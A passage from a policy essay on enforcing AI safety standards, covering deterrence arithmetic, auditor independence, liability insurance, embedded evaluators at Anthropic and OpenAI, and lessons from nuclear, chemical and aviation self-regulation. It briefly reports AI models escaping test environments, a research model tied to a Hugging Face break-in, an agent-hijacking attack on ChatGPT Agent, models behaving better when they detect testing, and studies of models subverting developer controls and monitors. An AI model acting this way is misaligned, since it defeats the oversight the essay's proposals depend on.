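Errors are easier to correct in wage setting than in AI safety. If a German settlement was too high, the Bundesbank could raise interest rates and the parties could settle for less the following year, although people lost jobs in the meantime and some stayed unemployed for a long time. A union that defied the bank also learned whether the bank would carry out its threats. Developers can't safely test an AI regulator this way on the largest risks, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its files have been stolen and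 copied. The regulator would have to earn a reputation for carrying out its threats on smaller matters, such as fining a developer that reports an incident late.

The Bundesbank's habit of commenting on wage negotiations while they were still open is the part of the lesson that applies best to AI. An AI regulator could respond publicly to each draft of a standard, saying which clauses it would reject and what it would impose instead. Developers would then know, before they signed anything, what they would face if they failed to reach an agreement.

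Such comments matter only if the regulator can act on the agreement. Hall and Franzese predicted that Germany would be one of the biggest losers from the euro, because a European central bank setting one policy for many countries could not respond directly to a German wage settlement. An AI regulator in a small market, by contrast, could respond directly to a worldwide agreement among developers, but its strongest threat might be the loss of a few customers.

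## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Before a regulator can punish a breach, it has to discover it, and some breaches will escape notice. A developer that is thinking of breaking a standard therefore weighs its gain against a penalty it may never pay. The economist Gary Becker set out this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be the gain from a breach, p the probability that the regulator detects it, and F the penalty. The breach doesn't pay if

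p × F > G.

In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a firm that rushed past a careful rival got 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the regulator detects one breach in five, the penalty must exceed 2/0.2 = 10 to deter cheating, twice what the firm earns by cheating successfully. If it detects half of all breaches, any penalty above 4 is enough.

### The limits of fines

Legislators often cap fines at a percentage of turnover. If the cap is 3%, a developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion can be fined at most $1.8 billion. If the regulator detects half of all breaches, the expected fine is at most $0.9 billion, so a breach pays if it adds more than that to profit. Even a short lead over a rival could be worth more than $0.9 billion to a company valued at $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, because that sum is less than 0.1% of the company's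 value.

If the regulator could also confiscate the profit from any breach it detected, a breach would be worthwhile only if it earned the company more than $1.8 billion. But the regulator would then need to prove in court how much the company had earned from a few weeks' lead.

Fines work worst against irreversible harm. Suppose a disaster would cause damage of 1,000, and a precaution costing 2 would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents expected damage of 10, so the firm ought to take it. But a firm with assets of 100 can't lose more than 100, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 1, which is less than the precaution costs. A larger fine after the disaster wouldn't change this, because the firm would already have lost everything it owns.

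The regulator can avoid this problem by punishing the firm for skipping the precaution, before any disaster happens. The firm gains only 1 by skipping it, so with a 0.2 chance of being caught, a fine above 5 is enough to deter it, and the firm can afford that. This is a strong reason to write standards for containment and monitoring instead of relying on lawsuits after an accident.

### Delay, suspension, expulsion and personal liability

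A developer that skips a safety test is often trying to save time, so a compulsory delay can cancel the gain. If skipping the test saves four weeks and the regulator detects half of such breaches, a delay of more than eight weeks removes the incentive, as long as each week is worth about the same. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the monetary value of a week, and the penalty becomes heavier as the race becomes more valuable. However, the delay also helps rivals, who may be no more careful.

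Suspending a release punishes the developer and keeps a possibly dangerous model away from the public. But it does nothing about research models like the one that led the Hugging Face break-in, so a regulator also needs the power to halt training and internal use.

Expulsion from an industry body punishes a company only if membership is valuable to it. An American securities broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, but an AI developer that leaves a voluntary body can keep training models, and the body can no longer inspect it. Expelling the least careful developer from such a body could therefore leave it with less supervision than its competitors.

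Shareholders pay a company's fines, while the manager who took the risk may have left. Personal liability lets a regulator punish that manager. Since 2016 British banks have had to name a senior manager for each important function, and regulators can fine or ban managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An AI standard could similarly make each developer name the person with authority to stop a training run. But staff who fear for their careers may hide near misses, so it would be better to reserve personal penalties for concealment and recklessness, and to protect anyone who reports an incident promptly.

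### The pyramid of sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if the firm fails to respond. They draw the options as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

| Level, from the bottom | Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Possible use under a containment standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Inspectors discuss a gap in monitoring with the developer |
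| 2 | Warning letter | The regulator sets a deadline for closing the gap |
| 3 | Civil penalty | The developer pays a fine for each day after the deadline |
| 4 | Criminal penalty | Prosecutors charge managers who concealed an escape |
| 5 | Licence suspension | Training stops until inspectors approve the repairs |
| 6 | Licence revocation | The developer may no longer train frontier models |

The argument for escalating sanctions is that punishing a first mistake makes cooperative firms resentful and secretive, but calculating firms exploit a regulator that only ever persuades. The threat of severe sanctions gives firms a reason to settle early. Intermediate sanctions matter just as much, because if a regulator can only close a company down, nobody will believe it would do so over a late report.

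Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries in a second pyramid. At the bottom, the state lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, where each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. After that comes direct regulation, with increasingly automatic punishment. The fallback standard is a similar threat, since developers that can't agree lose their part in writing the rules.

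If a model escapes from its test environment, the regulator should be able to order an immediate halt as a precaution and decide later whether anyone deserves punishment. A halt that implies no blame is also easier for a developer to accept. Slow escalation suits only problems that can wait, such as a factory leaking slightly more than it is allowed to, where the regulator can return next month.

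### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Sanctions don't work if the auditor's report is false. The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits by private firms. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 factories.

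For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were more accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. An implausible number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

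The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Those factories had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects.

More inspections alone achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment in which the same four economists doubled the regulator's inspection rate at some Gujarati factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was already targeting the most suspicious plants, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters.

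Credit ratings show what can happen when nobody corrects the conflict of interest. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely issuers of debt are to repay it, and since the 1970s the issuers have paid for most of these ratings. An issuer could approach several agencies and hire the one likely to rate its debt highest. America's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

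Payment wasn't the only cause, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolates the effect of payment better. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In the years between, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings on average than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, the difference disappeared.

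### Four possible checkers

Public institutes, licensed verifiers, embedded evaluators and insurers could all check whether AI developers comply. The table shows how each would usually get its work and what it would lose by missing a breach.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it loses by missing a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Government | Taxpayers | Reputation and political support |
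| Licensed verifier | The developer, in most proposals | The developer | Its licence, if government finds out |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's donors | Reputation |
| Insurer | The developer, among insurers willing to cover it | The developer, through premiums | Its own capital |

A public institute has no fees to lose and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found. CAISI at first believed that attackers couldn't exploit them, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. However, OpenAI gave CAISI access under a voluntary agreement,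 and an institute that needs companies' permission to test their products will find it awkward to recommend fining them. Its staff also answer to a government that may want its own country's companies to win.

Competing private regulators, licensed by the government, could add expertise without making government do all the testing. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

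*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary membership. A developer that meets a private body's heightened standard of care gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He would have the whole company supervised rather than each model, because models change almost weekly. Company-wide supervision suits containment well, since it covers models for internal use. A verifier could also pass safety information between rivals that hesitate to share it directly.

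Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that builder, tester and standard-setter would become three separate entities. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the model, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), replies that formal separation isn't enough because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, including under several American laws and bills. A strict verifier could then lose its clients to a lenient one.

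The Gujarat experiment suggests that government could remedy this by assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a levy and repeating some of their tests. But random assignment removes much of the competition that attracts people to the model. Verifiers could still compete for licences, with the government renewing the licences of those whose findings best match the repeat tests.

Paying verifiers for every breach they find may also backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model to show that developers may adapt to how hard verifiers look, so that verifiers find fewer breaches and lose interest in better methods. The paper recommends paying verifiers by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught.

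### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers already check factories and ships because they pay for the accidents. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance to hired verifiers because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risks.

In the disaster example, a firm with assets of 100 had no reason to spend 2 on a precaution. If the law makes it insure against the full damage of 1,000, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, is 20 without the precaution and 10 with it. Spending 2 now saves the firm 10 in premiums. But if the insurer can't see whether the firm has taken the precaution, it must charge the same premium either way. The firm then has even less reason to be careful than it did without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the disaster, a problem economists call moral hazard.

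Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Insurance can help most where firms would otherwise be too careless, for example because they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, are racing for market share or are overconfident. Trout finds all three problems among frontier developers. Whether insurers succeed in reducing harm depends on the tools they have, such as pricing each firm's risk, monitoring it and refusing cover to firms that ignore safety rules. Insurers competing for customers have sometimes underpriced risks or settled for superficial compliance checks.

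Trout therefore recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, and a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, which the insured firms own together, as in nuclear power. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to watch each other. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they cover, because a captive doesn't move the loss to anyone with a reason to be stricter than the company itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

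The main objection is that insurers lack data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that they don't know how often AI losses occur or how large they are. It proposes a federal database of incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, and a government backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The database would help with common failures but would be of little use in estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A generous backstop would also bring back the moral hazard.

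Insurers could also push developers to hire independent auditors. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, has founded a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that large companies buying AI models might demand audits before relying on the models, and that insurers or investors could do the same. The institute's donors include the AI insurer that employs Trout.

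### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over the internet, and used five tasks. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it, and METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

Embedded evaluators have continuing, employee-level access to a developer's systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside a company before the company considers releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every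 use of a model, and outsiders can't learn that by questioning the model.

After promising such access in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI argued with the evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. The Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carried by NDTV, reported that both companies had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

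Anthropic conceded part of this. In October, it gave six METR employees offices, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

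Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

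OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are tighter. In a pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't decide on their own to reveal what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't verified that its fixes worked.

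The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are broader, but each has a limited scope. Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to say publicly what it couldn't examine as essential to the deal.

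METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a basic task for a compliance auditor.

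The rules on talking to staff have attracted the most criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

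OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them over time. Three safety researchers whom it had recently dismissed think the company has retreated from the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the individual evaluators and can set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. A common standard could settle these questions for every developer, so that no company could offer an evaluator worse terms than its rivals do.

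### What an audit can establish

Better access doesn't make the tests reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Agents also produce far more material than investigators can read. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones reports.

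An inspector can still time a halt, compare a developer's incident reports with its logs, and check that monitors were running when the developer says they were. Even without a reliable test for a danger, an auditor can judge whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion about it. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

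The public may be unable to check an auditor's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence and have to trust them. A regulator with the right to see the unredacted report could check the reasoning on the public's behalf.

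Unreliable tests also weaken deterrence. Suppose an audit flags a careless developer with probability q and a careful one with probability f. Being careful then reduces the expected penalty by (q − f)F, so the deterrence condition becomes

(q − f) × F > G.

If the audit flags 50% of careless developers and 30% of careful ones, carelessness raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. To deter a breach that gains a developer 2, the penalty must therefore again exceed 10, even though the audit catches half of breaches rather than one in five. With a penalty of 10, a careful developer would expect to pay 3 on average despite complying. If the audit flags both kinds equally often, no penalty will deter carelessness.

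Heavy fines should depend on facts that an auditor can establish reliably, such as a late incident report or a monitor that was switched off. Doubtful test results are a better reason for delay and further testing, because a mistaken delay sets a developer back some weeks, whereas ignoring a correct warning could do far more harm. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No court would fine a company on that basis, but a regulator could reasonably require stronger safeguards until the doubt was settled.

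## Evidence from nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

To improve safety, American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, chemical manufacturers follow a common code, and airlines pool their data on near misses. Each industry started doing this after serious accidents and already had a public regulator at the time.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter public regulation, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews and gives the fullest account of what followed. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and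 credits INPO with much of the improvement. His title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry.

INPO's objectives go beyond the legal minimum, but each utility decides how to meet them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the binding rules, licenses reactors, and can fine operators or shut reactors down.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO was then inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and reporting. About a third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that one inspection and had to come from utilities other than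 the plant's owner.

INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grades confidential. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. A 5 means the plant shuts down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4.

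Insurance adds to the pressure. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the operator's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, concludes that the plants in effect insure each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, so fear for the industry's political survival probably mattered more.

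INPO has no legal power over its members, and its relationship with the NRC has always been awkward. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports at each plant and check that the utility had told the NRC about any serious problem, but they could not take the reports away or base enforcement action on them.

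The public lost some information as a result. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved a type of relief valve whose faulty settings could disable a safety system. GAO told the NRC to publish such notices anyway. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and accused the NRC of failing to address problems that INPO had found. INPO complained, by contrast, that NRC staff were interfering in plant management.

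At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO recognised the problem early but couldn't get the company to fix it. In December 1984 its evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC learned that operators regularly slept on duty and ordered it to shut down. Early in 1988, with the reactors still idle, INPO's president wrote to the company's board blaming its senior management, and the two top executives left. The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in 1989.

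Confidential criticism had failed for more than two years before the shutdown. INPO's opinion had much more influence once the plant was earning nothing and needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

The nuclear industry's performance improved greatly over INPO's first three decades. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but no longer had any such shutdowns. American reactors' output also rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Output doesn't measure safety directly, but the increase is relevant because a plant that often breaks down cannot sustain such high output.

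Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members. Other things changed in the same decades. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and in June 1991 it added a rule on maintenance, as GAO (1990) records in a later update. Operators gained experience, some of the worst plants closed, and in the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably helped, because its inspections covered the practices that improved, but nobody can say how much.

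Fewer shutdowns don't guarantee that a plant is safe either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had found it. The NRC had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which its staff wanted the reactor shut for inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC did this largely to spare the company the cost.

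### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada.

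Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes set out practices for companies to follow but did not specify the results they had to achieve. For instance, companies had to reduce waste continually, but a programme to save paper in the offices could satisfy this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider checked it. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member but had never done so.

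King and Lenox tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must send to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

A simple total of emissions would treat food colouring and chlorine gas alike, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They divided the pounds emitted by the size of the accidental spill that a company must report to the government. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, whose limit is 5,000 pounds. They then calculated

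relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

where the expected figure depends on the plant's size and line of business in that year. A company's score is the average for its plants, with more weight on the larger ones.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after the programme began, but the speed-up came from non-members, while members kept improving at their earlier pace.

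The finding that members did worse is uncertain. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, although that test had little statistical power because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The weaker conclusion that membership did not make firms improve faster is much safer.

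Later research found the same for pollution but not for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. In a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method, which compares members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

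The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002, and from 2005 it required members to be certified by outside auditors. If the lack of independent checks had been the main weakness, members should then have improved more than other firms. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

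Neither study proves that certification achieved nothing, since serious accidents are rare and a modest effect could be hard to detect. But there are good reasons to expect little from it. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, not that it polluted less. Companies also hired their own auditors, like the Gujarati factories whose auditors mostly reported what their clients wanted.

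### Aviation's safety team

After several fatal airline crashes in the mid-1990s, a White House commission set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and government agencies, and it decides by consensus. Some joint teams analyse the causes of accidents, and others choose remedies. By 2018 members had adopted more than 100 remedies.

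Airlines adopt the remedies voluntarily, but FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains that the agency's inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may increase their surveillance of an airline that has not. For reckless or deliberate violations, the FAA takes legal action and can withdraw an airline's right to fly.

The team depends on people reporting their own mistakes. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report honest errors without punishment, and a related programme pools data from operators that account for 99% of American airline flights. In 2017, for example, a crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway by mistake. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so they had seen only the taxiway lights. The report meant the FAA could fix the fault before another crew made the same mistake.

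CAST can also use later remedies to correct earlier ones. Cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground have almost ended one common type of crash. Shared data showed that the systems sometimes gave false warnings, which pilots were learning to ignore. CAST developed two changes that reduced these false warnings.

According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. A document on the website of the road safety agency NHTSA (2016) credits CAST's approach with the whole reduction, but the FAA's own page also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. These effects are hard to separate. For example, the FAA made the ground warning systems compulsory for airliners in 2000. Fatal crashes were also rare enough that a few bad years before 1998 could make the later decline look larger. CAST very likely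 contributed, but the 83% also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing data and found 85 earlier events, in just over three years, in which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close near the airport.

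### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was a member of CAST, but the FAA certified its new aircraft through a different procedure. The FAA had too few engineers to examine every part of a design, so it let Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed them. About 45 FAA officials oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees.

Boeing was competing with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX. It added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

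A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood the MCAS software, partly because Boeing made it more powerful during development without updating key documents. In 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing had concealed important information and that the FAA's oversight had failed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

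After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. But the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, though the criminal penalty was about a tenth of that and most of the rest went to airlines.

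The 83% fall in fatality risk reported by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) covers American flights up to 2008. Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened abroad a decade later, so the figure would be the same even if the MAX's certification had been far worse.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the standard | Who checked | What happened to violators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO, above the NRC's legal minimum | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities; the NRC separately | Low grades before other chief executives; NRC fines and shutdowns | Far fewer automatic shutdowns, but no comparison group |
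| Responsible Care | Trade association | Each company; outside auditors from 2005 | Peer pressure; no expulsions in the first decade | No faster fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| CAST | Industry and government jointly, by consensus | Airlines, through shared data; FAA inspectors | No penalty for honest mistakes; FAA action for reckless ones | Fatal risk fell 83%, with several causes |
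| 737 MAX certification | The FAA | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA | A 20-month grounding and a settlement, after the crashes | 346 deaths |

### Shared exposure and what else it needs

These differences may exist because self-regulation works when an accident at one firm hurts all the others, when firms can see each other's performance, and when a regulator can punish firms that ignore their peers. King and Lenox suggest part of this when they compare Responsible Care with INPO, where the NRC was an informed outsider that could impose real sanctions.

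Shared exposure to accidents does not by itself give a company enough reason to take precautions. Suppose an accident at any of 26 utilities would cost each of them 100, and one utility can lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point at a cost of 3. The precaution saves that utility only 1 on average, so it has no financial reason to take it. But the other 25 utilities save 25 in total, so they have a strong reason to press for it. They can succeed only if they know that the utility has skipped the precaution and can impose a penalty greater than 2, through embarrassment, higher premiums or a report to the regulator.

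Firms' exposure to each other's accidents can also fall without any firm becoming safer. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after Responsible Care began. If a common badge persuades the public that one firm's accident is weak evidence about the rest, each of the other 25 firms in the example might lose 5 instead of 100. Together they would then gain only 1.25 from the precaution, which is less than the penalty they would need to impose. King and Lenox also argue that a trade association that exists to protect a reputation can work on public opinion instead of the underlying problem.

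The chemical industry provides the best evidence that exposure matters, because the same programme, with the same weak sanctions, seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, whereas routine emissions attract less attention. A simpler explanation, however, is that an explosion also destroys the company's own plant, so a company might use its peers' advice on preventing one even if it cared nothing about those peers.

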